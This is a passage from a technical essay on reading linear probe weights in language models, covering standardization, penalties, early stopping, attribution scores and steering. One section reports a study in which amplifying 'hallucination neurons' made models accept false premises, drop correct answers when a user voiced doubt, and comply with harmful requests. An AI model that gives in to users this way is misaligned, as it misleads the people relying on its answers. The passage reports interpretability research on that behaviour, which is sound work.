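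Nathans and colleagues recommend starting with beta weights and adding at least one other measure whenever the predictors are correlated. One measure they suggest, which takes almost no extra work, is the product of each feature's fully standardized beta weight and its correlation with the outcome. These products add up to R², and for the two neurons they are 1 and 0. However, they can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares of R².

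### Correlated activations in language models

Weights and patterns differ in the same way in probes on language models. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. They copied activations from individual reasoning tokens into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether it answered correctly. Linear probes learned to predict this from the copied activations. There were 150 probes, one for each combination of 25 tasks, two models and three layers per model.

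The median cosine similarity between a probe's raw weights and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which correspond to angles of more than 70 degrees. The median similarity between the pattern and the difference between the class means was 0.99, so those two vectors typically pointed in nearly the same direction.

The weights were also less stable than the patterns. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two versions that differed most. The median similarity for the weights was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other, compared with 0.99 for the patterns. They standardized the activations before fitting but converted the weights back to original units for this comparison, so their figures apply to raw weights. Beta weights could be closer to or further from a standardized pattern.

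Correlated activations also make it hard to judge from the weights whether two probes have learned the same thing. Researchers usually compare probes by the cosine similarity of their weights. The formality probe has weights (1, −1), and a second probe that uses only x₂ has weights (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.71, or −0.67 with beta weights, which suggests a strong negative relationship. But the first probe measures formality and the second measures length, which are unrelated.

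Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, recommend a measure that takes the covariances into account:

similarity(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv)

This formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the data, which is zero for the two probes above. It uses both the variances and the covariances in Σ, whereas standardizing uses only the variances.

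They tested the new measure on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks. They measured how well a probe trained on one dataset separated the classes in another, and compared that probe with one trained on the second dataset. The new measure explained at least 93% of the variation in performance in every condition, while ordinary cosine similarity explained between 6% and 72%. Cosine similarity did worst on the general language tasks, where the new measure explained 94%.

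These results suggest that many differences between two probes' weights have almost no effect on how they score texts, so one should be careful about reading much into the exact weight on any one coordinate. The results don't provide a new ranking of features, since the measure compares whole probes.

### Hallucination neurons

A study of hallucination, in which a model confidently gives a false answer, shows how correlated activations can affect a published list of neurons. Gao and colleagues asked models each trivia question ten times and kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They looked for neurons that distinguished the wrong answers from the correct ones.

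They did not use activations directly. A neuron can be very active and still contribute little to the layer's output if its outgoing weights are small, so they used a measure called CETT:

CETT = length of the vector the neuron adds / length of the layer's whole MLP output

Gao and colleagues averaged this quantity over the tokens that stated the answer and separately over the remaining tokens. They then trained an L1-penalized logistic probe to distinguish the answer tokens of hallucinated responses from everything else, and called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. They chose the penalty strength based on both the probe's accuracy and the model's performance on trivia when the selected neurons were suppressed.

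Fewer than one neuron in a thousand was kept in each of six models. On new trivia responses, probes using these H-neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron probes also did better on biomedical questions, although they were trained only on trivia. The random neurons did better only in Llama-3.1-8B on questions about things that don't exist, where they scored 51% and the H-neurons scored 43%.

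Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and comply with harmful requests. In Gemma-3-4B, however, the rate of giving in to a doubtful user rose and then fell as the factor grew. The effect was stronger in the three smaller models than in the three larger ones. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, and that hallucination is one result of it.

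CETT uses the length of the vector that a neuron adds, so it doesn't depend on the neuron's arbitrary unit. But some neurons' contributions vary much more than others, and Gao and colleagues don't describe standardizing the CETT values before fitting. Their weights are therefore raw weights in a common unit. Multiplying them by the standard deviations afterwards wouldn't change which neurons are on the list, because it can't change a weight's sign or make a zero weight nonzero. Standardizing first could change the list, because the penalty's effect depends on a feature's scale. CETT also ignores whether a neuron's activation is positive or negative.

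Gao and colleagues call the weights "directly interpretable" as each neuron's contribution to the log-odds of a hallucination. This is correct if the other neurons stay fixed. But a positive weight doesn't imply that a neuron is more active during hallucinations, as they also claim. If x₂ in the formality example were −n instead of n, its weight would be +1, but its correlation with formality would still be zero. Checking each selected neuron's correlation with the label would be an easy way to find such cases.

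In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model, with a somewhat different way of labelling responses. They passed all 348,160 neurons to the probe and don't mention standardizing them either. Detection worked again. On biomedical questions, the Gemma probe used only eight neurons and scored a randomly chosen hallucinated response above a randomly chosen correct one 97% of the time. On trivia, the figure was 81%.

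They then checked whether the probe needed the particular neurons it had selected or whether others would have worked too. They looked for strong correlations (above 0.7 in absolute value) between each selected neuron and any neuron that the probe had left out. They also refitted the probe on five random resamples of the data and measured the overlap between two fits as the number of neurons that both selected, divided by the number that at least one selected. Finally, they fitted a probe with an L2 penalty, which tends to share weight among correlated features, and counted how many of the neurons selected by the L1 probe were among those with the largest L2 weights.

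| Questions | Neurons selected | Strongly correlated with another neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked with L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches (NQ-Open) | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 were closely correlated with a neuron that the probe left out. An overlap of 0.47 means two lists of ten neurons would share about six. Cavus and colleagues attribute this to a known weakness of L1 penalties, which tend to keep an arbitrary member of a correlated group and set the others to zero. The probe may keep a different member if the data change slightly.

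Cavus and colleagues report the correlations only for selected neurons, so we don't know whether other neurons are strongly correlated with fewer neurons. Dividing by the same output length for every neuron in a layer could also make their CETT values correlated. The features also had unequal variances, which affects L1 and L2 weights differently, so differences in scale may explain part of the disagreement between the two rankings. The resampling test avoids this last problem because it repeats the same procedure each time, and agreement was still only moderate.

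Comparing datasets gives the clearest evidence that the list isn't unique. The neurons selected on biomedical questions and those selected on web searches did not overlap, yet the probe trained on web searches ranked a hallucinated biomedical response above a correct one 81% of the time. Different sets of neurons must therefore carry information about hallucination. The trivia and biomedical lists did share four neurons, far more than expected by chance, and one of these also appeared in the medical model's list.

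Cavus and colleagues also tested what happens when they switch the selected neurons off. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Model and questions | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

They interpret the statistically significant drops from switching the neurons off as confirmation that these neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. The evidence for this is fairly weak. On trivia, switching off random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half of the 2.4-point drop for the selected ones. On biomedical questions, switching off random neurons changed accuracy by twice as much as switching off the selected ones, though in the opposite direction. The significance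 test compared the selected neurons with the unchanged model, not with the random neurons.

It is also odd that switching off hallucination neurons made the models less accurate. This doesn't contradict the original interventions, which measured compliance and used more neurons (about 35 in Gemma-3-4B, against 9 here). Because of these differences, the second study neither confirms nor refutes the claim about compliance.

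Comparing the selected neurons with random ones is a weak test when the probe chooses among near-duplicates. As a stricter test for future work, Cavus and colleagues propose intervening on neurons that the probe left out but that correlate strongly with the selected ones. If this had the same effect as intervening on the selected neurons, the nonzero weights would identify a group of neurons, but the probe's choice within that group would be largely arbitrary.

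## Standardizing before fitting and rescaling after fitting

A researcher can compute beta weights by fitting the probe on raw activations and then multiplying each weight by its feature's standard deviation. Alternatively, the researcher can standardize every feature before fitting, so that the fitted weights are already beta weights. The two procedures give identical numbers for some probes, but for many probes on language models the results differ, and the difference can be a factor of 100 or more.

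Standardizing before fitting and rescaling after fitting give the same weights for a least-squares probe with no penalty, as long as there are more examples than features and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Such a probe has a single best set of weights, so the best weights on standardized features are the best raw weights, each multiplied by its feature's standard deviation s. Subtracting the mean changes only the constant b₀.

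An unpenalized logistic probe behaves the same way unless some weighted sum of the features separates the two classes perfectly. In that case, scaling up the separating weights always improves the fit, so no finite weights are best and the result depends on any penalty added or on when training stops.

### What an L2 penalty does to narrow features

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have a mean of zero, so that each weight can be worked out separately. Let b be the weight an unpenalized probe would find and w the weight the penalized probe chooses. Using w instead of b adds s²(b − w)² to the average squared error, and the L2 penalty adds λw². The probe therefore minimizes

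s²(b − w)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives s²(b − w) = λw, and so

w = b × s² / (s² + λ)

(This λ is relative to the average error. The matrix formula for linear probes used the total error, so its λ is larger by a factor of the number of examples.)

If the researcher fits the probe first and then multiplies each weight by its feature's standard deviation s, the beta weight is β × s²/(s² + λ), where β is the unpenalized beta weight and λ is the penalty strength. If the researcher standardizes first, every feature has a standard deviation of 1, so the beta weight is β/(1 + λ). Standardizing first shrinks all the weights by the same factor, while rescaling afterwards shrinks weights more for features with smaller standard deviations.

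Take λ = 1 and two neurons with the same unpenalized beta weight:

| | s | b | β | Fitted raw weight | Rescaled after fitting | Standardized before fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide neuron | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Narrow neuron | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.0099 | 0.5 |

The two neurons are equally useful for prediction, but rescaling after fitting makes the wide one look 100 times as important. To contribute fully, the wide neuron needs a weight of only 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the penalty. The narrow neuron needs a weight of 10, which would add 100, so the fit removes almost all of its contribution.

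The two raw weights are equal only because of the numbers chosen here. For features with equal β, the fitted raw weight is largest when s = √λ and shrinks as s moves away from that value in either direction. A third neuron with s = 1 and b = 1 would have a raw weight of 0.5, larger than the other two. Ranking features by raw weight from a penalized probe can therefore place those of intermediate spread higher, and λ determines which spreads those are.

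Both beta weights are correct, but they describe different probes. The value 0.0099 measures how much the narrow neuron's term varies in the probe fitted on raw activations, and 0.5 comes from the probe fitted on standardized activations. Rescaling an existing probe's weights is appropriate for explaining its scores. It can mislead a researcher who wants to know which neurons carry the information, because a probe fitted on raw activations may make little use of a neuron just because its activations have a small scale.

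The difference disappears only when the penalty is very weak. λ would have to be about 0.0001 to bring the narrow neuron's rescaled weight to 0.99. With a very strong penalty, the raw weight on each feature becomes proportional to the feature's covariance with the outcome, and the weight on each standardized feature becomes proportional to its correlation with the outcome.

This matters when features are correlated. In the formality example, where x₁ responds to formality plus text length and x₂ only to length, the unpenalized beta weights were 2.24 and −2. With standardized features and λ = 1, they become 0.28 and −0.125. With λ = 10, the weight on x₂ is only 8% of the size of the weight on x₁. A penalty on standardized features moves the ranking away from the unpenalized beta weights and towards each feature's correlation with the label, which is an improvement for finding neurons that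 represent formality. A paper's ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper reports λ.

### Which dimensions dominate the penalty

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) notes that ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty) does not give equivalent results under different scalings, and that standardizing first is a convention in practice. Probing papers that standardize often cite this problem, but it is easy to state backwards.

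*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* justifies its scaler on the grounds that the L2 penalty applies uniformly to large weights, so "high-variance dimensions dominate the penalty" unless the researcher standardizes. In the example, however, the low-variance dimension dominates the penalty. At the weights from an unpenalized fit, the narrow neuron would contribute 100 of the 100.01 total. The wide neuron adds very little to the penalty, so it ends up dominating the probe's score.

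The sentence is right if it means that the penalty shrinks the weights of high-variance dimensions less. Taken literally, it is true only in a special case. When every standard deviation is well below √λ, higher-variance dimensions get larger fitted weights and so account for more of the penalty, but only because the penalty has shrunk the weights of lower-variance dimensions even further. Either reading justifies standardizing, since the study fits 2,560 coordinates on about 480 training prompts, where the penalty has a lot of influence on the weights.

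Standardizing features before fitting is equivalent to leaving them in their original units and giving each one its own penalty. Larsson and Wallin (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, show that the L2 penalty on feature j becomes λs_j²b_j² and the L1 penalty becomes λs_j|b_j|. Some software uses this equivalence, including the Stata package *lassopack* (2019), which by default adjusts the penalties instead of the data and returns coefficients in the original units. These coefficients look like those from a fit without standardization, but multiplying each by s_j gives the weights from standardizing before fitting, so a researcher needs to know how the software handled scaling before rescaling its output.

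### L1 penalties and rare latents

With an L1 penalty, the choice of procedure can decide whether a feature is in the probe at all. For uncorrelated features, minimizing half the average squared error plus λ|w| gives a weight of size

|w| = max(|b| − λ/s², 0)

With λ = 0.5, the wide neuron keeps a raw weight of 0.095, or 0.95 after rescaling. The narrow neuron would need a raw weight above 50 to stay nonzero, so its weight is zero. On standardized features, the size of each weight is max(|β| − λ, 0), which is 0.5 for both neurons.

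(This comes on top of an L1 probe's arbitrary choice among correlated neurons.)

Larsson and Wallin scaled the features of four real datasets in two ways, either standardizing each feature or dividing it by its largest absolute value, and then chose λ by cross-validation. On the triazines dataset, the five features with the largest coefficients after standardizing all had coefficients of zero under the other method. On another dataset, two of the top five had coefficients of zero. On a third, none did, although some of the five coefficients changed considerably.

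For yes-or-no features, which behave like autoencoder latents that are either on or off, standardizing has different effects with L2 and L1 penalties. The earlier pair of latents each add 2 to the score when on, but one is on in 50% of texts and the other in 1%, so their beta weights are 1.0 and 0.20. An L2 penalty with λ = 1 on standardized features halves both weights, so each latent now adds 1 to the score when on. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.25 reduces the common latent's beta weight to 0.75 and removes the rare latent.

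Larsson and Wallin show that to make L1 selection independent of how often a latent fires, one has to divide by the variance instead of the standard deviation. When the data are noisy, however, their formulas imply that a probe scaled this way will almost certainly select a feature as it becomes extremely rare, even if it is unrelated to the outcome. For an elastic net, which mixes L1 and L2 penalties, they find that no such scaling removes the dependence on frequency, so the researcher has to adjust the penalties directly.

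One simulation had 500 observations and 1,000 binary features, 20 of which had real effects of equal size. The share of ones varied across these 20 features from 50% to 99%. Without scaling, the estimate for the feature with 99% ones was consistently zero, although its effect was as large as the others'. A feature that is zero in 99% of cases would have the same problem, and many latents are nonzero in less than 1% of cases.

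### Early stopping

Even without an explicit penalty, a probe's weights can be shrunk toward zero. Many researchers fit probes by gradient descent, which starts with all weights at zero and changes them step by step. If training stops before the weights converge, those that change slowly end up too small.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, give an exact formula for very small steps. For uncorrelated features, the weight after training time t (the number of steps times the step size) is

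w = b × (1 − e^(−ts²))

At t = 1, the wide neuron has essentially reached its full weight of 0.1. The narrow neuron has a weight of 0.0995, about 1% of the 10 it would eventually reach. Rescaling these weights gives 1.0 and 0.00995, almost the same as with the L2 penalty at λ = 1. Standardizing first gives both neurons a weight of 0.63.

Early stopping resembles an L2 penalty in general. Ali and colleagues compare stopping at time t with a penalty of λ = 1/t, and prove that the expected squared error of the stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the penalized ones. When features are correlated, both methods shrink the combinations of features that vary least, and standardizing changes which combinations those are.

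This could happen in NeuroX, a Python toolkit for analysing neurons. Its linear probe sets both penalties to zero by default, but it trains for only 10 passes through the data. The toolkit then ranks neurons by the absolute size of their weights, without multiplying by the standard deviation.

The formula above doesn't apply directly, because NeuroX trains with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. In a typical step, Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate, here 0.001. With 10,000 tokens in batches of 32, there are about 3,130 steps, so no weight is likely to get much beyond 3. The wide neuron's weight can reach 0.1 in about the first hundred steps, but the narrow neuron's can't get near 10. After rescaling, the narrow neuron's beta weight would be at most about 0.3, even though the researcher never chose a penalty. Training for longer and checking that the ranking has stopped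 changing would reveal the problem.

### More features than examples

Probes on language models often have thousands of features and only a few hundred examples. Infinitely many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and training selects one of them even when the probe is unpenalized and trained to convergence. For least squares, the formula of Ali and colleagues shows that gradient descent from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. As λ approaches zero, the L2-penalized solution converges to the same weights.

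Since the sum of squared weights depends on the units, so does the solution. Suppose a probe has only two training texts. After subtracting the means, the wide neuron's activations are 10 and −10, the narrow neuron's are 0.1 and −0.1, and the outcomes are 1 and −1. Any pair of weights fits perfectly if

10w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1

The solution with the smallest sum of squared weights has weights of about 0.1 and 0.001. Rescaling them after fitting gives beta weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001, a ratio of 10,000. If the features are standardized first, the weights must satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1, and the solution with the smallest sum of squares is 0.5 and 0.5.

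The two probes differ, although both fit the training texts perfectly. For a new text in which the wide neuron is at its mean and the narrow neuron is one standard deviation above its mean, the first probe gives a score of 0.0001 and the second gives 0.5. The two training texts don't show which score is right, because the neurons always moved together.

A logistic probe with more features than examples can usually separate the classes perfectly, so without a penalty its weights have no finite best value. As with least squares, the scale of the features then affects which neurons the probe relies on. Weakening the penalty therefore makes standardizing before fitting and rescaling after fitting give similar weights only if there are enough examples.

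### Z-scores and the layers of BERT

Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021) ran the most direct experiment on how standardizing changes a ranking of neurons. In *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, they trained a linear classifier to predict each word's part of speech from all the neurons in a model, either BERT or XLNet. They used an existing method that ranks neurons by their weights and has an elastic-net penalty. They did this once with raw activations and once with standardized activations (z-scores).

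There were 9,984 neurons. (The paper describes this as 12 layers of 768, but that would be 9,216. The total matches 13 layers, with the embedding layer included.)

In BERT, the last layer went from contributing the fewest top neurons with raw activations to being among the layers that contributed the most with z-scores. In XLNet, the embedding layer, which comes before any of the model's processing, went from no top neurons to more than any other layer. The next layer had dominated the raw ranking but contributed relatively few top neurons after z-scoring. The two versions would lead to quite different conclusions about where these models store grammatical information.

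Z-scoring puts the weights in units of standard deviations and also makes the penalty fall evenly on all neurons. Sajjad and colleagues didn't report a third ranking, by the raw probe's weights multiplied by the neurons' standard deviations, so we can't tell how much of the change in ranking came from the units and how much from the penalty. They called the experiment preliminary and didn't test which ranking was better, for example by removing the top neurons from each. No replication on newer models seems to have been published.

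Their other experiments suggest that scale also affects what a more powerful classifier learns. They trained a BiLSTM, a small neural network that processes words in order, on activations from XLNet. On a task of judging whether a sentence answers a question, using z-scores raised its performance from 69.6 to 80.7 with the embedding layer and from 66.6 to 82.2 with the last layer. Standardizing adds no information, and this network could in principle learn to undo any scaling of its inputs, so the gain probably came from easier training.

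In RoBERTa, another early model, however, Sajjad and colleagues found that performance on word-similarity and analogy tasks dropped suddenly in the last two layers after z-scoring. Those layers have extremely low variance, and they suggest that z-scoring may have amplified the layers' noise. This is plausible because, if a neuron with s = 0.1 varies only because of noise, a penalty on raw activations nearly eliminates its influence on the probe. After standardizing, the probe can use that neuron to fit chance patterns in the training data with no greater penalty than for any other neuron.

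They also caution that a neuron's variance may indicate its importance, and that z-scoring would erase this information. Z-scoring erases only part of it, because a beta weight still includes the neuron's standard deviation. The part it removes is the advantage that high-variance neurons have under the regularization penalty.

Whether wide features should have that advantage depends on what one expects before seeing the data. An L2 penalty on raw features amounts to expecting raw weights of similar size, and therefore larger beta weights for wide features. A penalty on standardized features amounts to expecting beta weights of similar size. Larsson and Wallin similarly write that the choice of scaling "equips our model with a belief" about how to penalize different types of features. There is little reason to expect raw weights of similar size for MLP neurons, whose units are arbitrary. That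 expectation is more reasonable for residual-stream coordinates, which mostly share a unit.

Statisticians who work with biological data have not reached a consensus either. *Better prediction by use of co-data* (2014) gives nearly the same two warnings as Sajjad and colleagues, that standardizing may remove some of the signal and make low-variance features unstable. It also tests a compromise that groups features by variance and learns a separate penalty for each group. In the paper's first study, this compromise had an AUC (the chance of scoring a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for standardized features and 0.76 for raw ones.

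However, the size of the effect varies between datasets. *Adaptive penalization in high-dimensional regression and classification with external covariates* (2018) cites a study of gene-activity data in which standardizing made no strong difference. A sensible check is to fit the probe with and without standardizing, then compare the two versions' accuracy on new texts and their rankings of the neurons. If both versions are equally accurate but rank the neurons differently, the data don't determine which neurons matter.

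### Converting weights for steering

Researchers also use probe weights for steering, in which they add a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The model works with raw activations, so weights from a standardized probe need converting first. If the fitted weight on a standardized feature is β, the equivalent raw weight and constant are

b = β / s

b₀ = β₀ − Σ βm / s

Here m is the feature's mean, β₀ is the constant of the standardized probe, and the sum runs over all features. With these values, the probe gives exactly the same scores on raw activations as the standardized probe gives on standardized activations. Steering does not use the constant.

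Theodoridis and colleagues use this conversion. They average the weights from ten training runs, divide each by the standard deviation used to standardize its feature, and scale the vector to a length of 1. To steer a model, they add multiples of this vector to its activations while it describes an image. Steering the presence of a pedestrian or a traffic barrel changed the description as intended in at least 94% of valid cases in each of the six models. A case counted as a success if any of the multiples they tried worked. In a model tuned for driving, steering the number of pedestrians succeeded in only 3 of 38 cases.

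Dividing each beta weight β by its feature's standard deviation s gives the direction that raises the probe's score fastest per unit of distance in raw activations. A researcher who instead wants to move each feature by a number of standard deviations proportional to β should add β × s to the raw activations, because one standard deviation of a feature equals s in raw units.

The choice matters a lot for the French-text probe, whose two neurons have standard deviations of 10 and 0.5 and beta weights of 3 and 1. The table shows how much each direction changes the two neurons when the researcher adds just enough of it to raise the score by 4.

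| Direction | Change in neuron A | Change in neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| β / s (the raw weights) | 0.29 (0.03 s) | 1.96 (3.9 s) |
| β, without conversion | 4.1 (0.41 s) | 1.4 (2.8 s) |
| β × s | 12 (1.2 s) | 0.2 (0.4 s) |

Adding the converted raw weights moves neuron B almost four standard deviations from its usual value and barely changes neuron A, which has the larger beta weight. Such an extreme activation could disrupt the model in ways that the probe's score doesn't reflect. Adding β × s keeps both neurons closer to values that occur in real texts. Adding the unconverted weights mixes units without a clear justification. Theodoridis and colleagues tested only the first direction, so their success rates don't show whether another would have worked better.

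If the features are uncorrelated, β × s points in the same direction as the activation pattern described by Haufe and colleagues. If they are correlated, the researcher can steer with the pattern itself or with the difference between the class means, which is easier to compute.

Mehrafarin and Konstas built their directions from the class means, which were more stable than their probe weights. The temporal-preference study describes its steering vector in two ways. Its section on probes mentions applying the saved scaler when extracting the probe's coefficients for steering, but its section on steering defines the vector as the difference between the mean raw activations for long-term and immediate choices. A difference between raw means is already in the model's units and needs no conversion.

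## Attribution scores for a probe compared with beta weights

A beta weight is one number per feature for a whole dataset. Researchers who want to explain a single output often use attribution scores, which measure how much each feature contributed to that output. They then average the scores over many texts to rank the features. For a linear probe, the common attribution methods reduce to short formulas, and some give the same ranking as beta weights.

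### Four scores and their formulas

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as a feature's activation rises. A linear probe's score changes by the feature's raw weight b for each unit of activation, so the gradient is b on every text.

Gradient times input multiplies the gradient b by the activation x, which gives b·x, the feature's term in the probe's score. Unlike the gradient, this product doesn't depend on the unit in which the activation is measured.

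Integrated gradients compares the text with a baseline x′, a set of activations that stands for missing information. The method moves all the activations in a straight line from the baseline to their actual values and averages the gradient along the way:

score = (x − x′) × average gradient between x′ and x

As *Detecting and Pruning Prominent but Detrimental Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) explains, averaging the gradients helps with saturation, where an output has levelled off and its gradient no longer reflects what brought it to that level. A linear probe's score never levels off because its gradient is b everywhere, so the attribution is b(x − x′).

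SHAP applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. It reveals the features' actual values one at a time, drawing the hidden ones from a background sample of other texts, and averages each feature's effect on the output over all possible orders. If the hidden values don't depend on the revealed ones, a feature's effect on a linear probe's output is the same in every order. Its score is then b(x − mean), which *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) calls Linear SHAP.

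The three neurons from the comparison of Achen's measures show how far apart these scores can be on one text:

| Neuron | Mean | Activation on this text | Gradient (b) | Gradient times input (b·x) | SHAP (b × (x − mean)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 | 0.3 | 4.2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 40 | 40.1 | 0.5 | 20.05 | 0.05 |

Neuron B has the largest gradient, C the largest gradient times input, and A the largest SHAP score. The SHAP scores add up to 2.05, the amount by which the probe's score for this text exceeds the average. A raises the score most, and B lowers it.

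These formulas apply to a logistic probe's log-odds. If a researcher attributes the probability p instead, the gradient becomes b × p(1 − p), which is b/4 when p is 50% but about b/100 when p is 99%. All features share the factor p(1 − p) on a given text, so their order on that text stays the same. But averages of gradient times input over many texts depend mostly on the texts where p is near 50%.

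Standardizing the features also changes what some of these methods compute. On standardized features, the gradient is the beta weight β. Gradient times input is β × (x − mean)/s, which equals the SHAP score, b(x − mean). A researcher who standardizes before computing gradient times input therefore switches from a zero baseline to a mean baseline, perhaps without noticing.

### From single texts to a ranking

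The root mean square of a feature's SHAP scores over the sample equals the absolute value of its beta weight, before any division by the outcome's standard deviation. Each score is the coefficient b times the activation's distance from its mean, so the root mean square is |b| × s, where s is the activation's standard deviation.

Researchers more often average the absolute scores. This gives |b| times the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the activations from their mean. Knauer and Rodner (2026) used this average in *In Search of Grandmother Cells* to choose neurons for probes on TabPFN, a model for tabular data. They note that for a linear probe on centred features, gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same ranking as SHAP.

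The probes did worse than a direct search over all pairs of neurons and concepts. However, the search optimized the same two measures used to judge the results, so this comparison is weak evidence about SHAP.

The two averages rank features identically if all the features' distributions have the same shape. For a normal distribution, the mean absolute deviation is about 0.80 times the standard deviation.

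Permutation importance takes a different approach. The researcher shuffles one feature's values among the texts, keeps the probe fixed and measures how much its error rises. Suppose e is the probe's error on a text and x′ is the activation that the text receives from another one. The new error is e − b(x′ − x), so the average squared error rises by

b² × average of (x′ − x)² − 2b × average of e(x′ − x)

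In a least-squares probe without a penalty, the errors on the training texts are uncorrelated with every feature, so the second term is zero on average. Two independent draws of a feature differ by 2s² in mean square, which leaves

rise in squared error = 2b²s² = 2β²

Shuffling a feature's values increases the probe's mean squared error twice as much as replacing the feature with its mean, because the shuffled values add variation. Shuffling ranks features in the same order as beta weights, even when the features are correlated.

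An L2 penalty can make the two rankings disagree. With a penalty of strength λ, the errors remain correlated with the features, so shuffling a feature raises the error on the training texts by 2b²(s² + λ). Suppose λ = 1, one feature has s = 2 and b = 0.5, and another has s = 0.5 and b = 1.8. Their beta weights are 1 and 0.9, but shuffling raises the error by 2.5 for the first and 8.1 for the second. If the researcher standardizes the features before fitting, the increase is 2β²(1 + λ) for every feature, and the two rankings agree again.

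### A rare latent that reverses the order

When distributions have different shapes, beta weights and average SHAP scores can disagree. Compare a normally distributed neuron with a latent that has an activation of 1 in 1% of texts and 0 in the rest:

| | Normal neuron | Latent on in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 1 | 12 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.0995 |
| Beta weight (root mean square SHAP) | 1.00 | 1.19 |
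| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Largest absolute score in 1,000 texts | about 3.4 | 11.9 |

The latent ranks first by beta weight, but its mean absolute SHAP score is less than a third of the neuron's. Its SHAP score is 11.88 when it is on and −0.12 when it is off. Squaring makes the rare large scores count for much more. A score of 12 adds as much to a sum of squares as 144 scores of 1, but only as much to a sum of absolute values as 12 scores of 1.

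The two measures rank the latent and the neuron differently whenever the latent's raw weight is between about 10 and about 40. The latent has the larger beta weight once its raw weight passes about 10, but it doesn't have the larger mean absolute SHAP value until its raw weight reaches about 40.

Beta weights show which features account for the variance of the probe's score. Mean absolute SHAP measures the typical size of a feature's contribution to a text's score, and here the neuron makes the larger contribution in about 90% of texts. To explain the score of one text, a researcher should use that text's attribution scores instead of either dataset-wide measure.

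### Zero and mean baselines

With a baseline of zero, a feature's average score is b times the feature's mean, which is Achen's level importance. The root mean square of the scores is |b| × √(s² + mean²), or about 3.2 for neuron A, 2.2 for B and 20 for C, so C ranks first. With a mean baseline, the root mean squares are the beta weights, and C ranks last.

Zero is a sensible baseline when it means something is absent, as it does for an autoencoder latent that is off. It makes less sense for a residual-stream coordinate such as the one in XLNet with a mean of 180, because zero is far outside that coordinate's normal range.

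*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) calls the mean a reasonable baseline for linear models, but warns that the mean of a discrete feature usually has no natural interpretation. For the latent that is on in half of the texts and adds 2 to the probe's score, a mean baseline gives an attribution of 1 when the latent is on and −1 when it is off, while a zero baseline gives 2 and 0. The −1 is correct as an explanation of why a text scored below average, but it would be misleading in a list of the concepts present in that text.

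SHAP still requires a choice of baseline, because for a linear probe, averaging over many background texts gives the same result as using their mean. A researcher can choose the background to suit the question. To explain why French texts score higher than others, a researcher would naturally use the non-French texts. Each feature's average score over the French texts is then b times the difference between its mean in the French texts and its mean in the non-French texts. These averages add up to the difference between the two classes' average probe scores.

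The baseline also matters when researchers use attribution to predict the effect of an intervention. *FlyHack* (2026) computed attributions for the connections in a visual-system model built from a map of real neural wiring, and compared them with the effect of intervening on each connection separately. The most important connections ranked high under every baseline tested, but the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the intervention that the baseline represented. For example, an attribution with a zero baseline estimates the effect of setting a connection to zero, which could be far from the effect of setting it to its mean.

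### SHAP with correlated features

The formula b(x − mean) fills in hidden features regardless of the revealed ones. When features are correlated, this can create combinations of activations that never occur. Conditional SHAP fills in hidden features with values that are plausible given the revealed ones.

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves the simple formula for independent features and derives a replacement for dependent ones. *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) shows that, for normally distributed features, each conditional score depends on all the probe's weights and on the covariances between the features, so a feature's own weight and activation are no longer enough to compute its score.

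In the formality example, x₁ responds to formality (z) plus text length (n), x₂ responds only to length, and the probe subtracts x₂ from x₁. If both quantities are normally distributed, the scores are:

| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, ignoring correlation | z + n | −n |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.6z + 0.1n | 0.4z − 0.1n |
| Root mean square, ignoring correlation | 2.24 | 2 |
| Root mean square, conditional | 0.63 | 0.45 |

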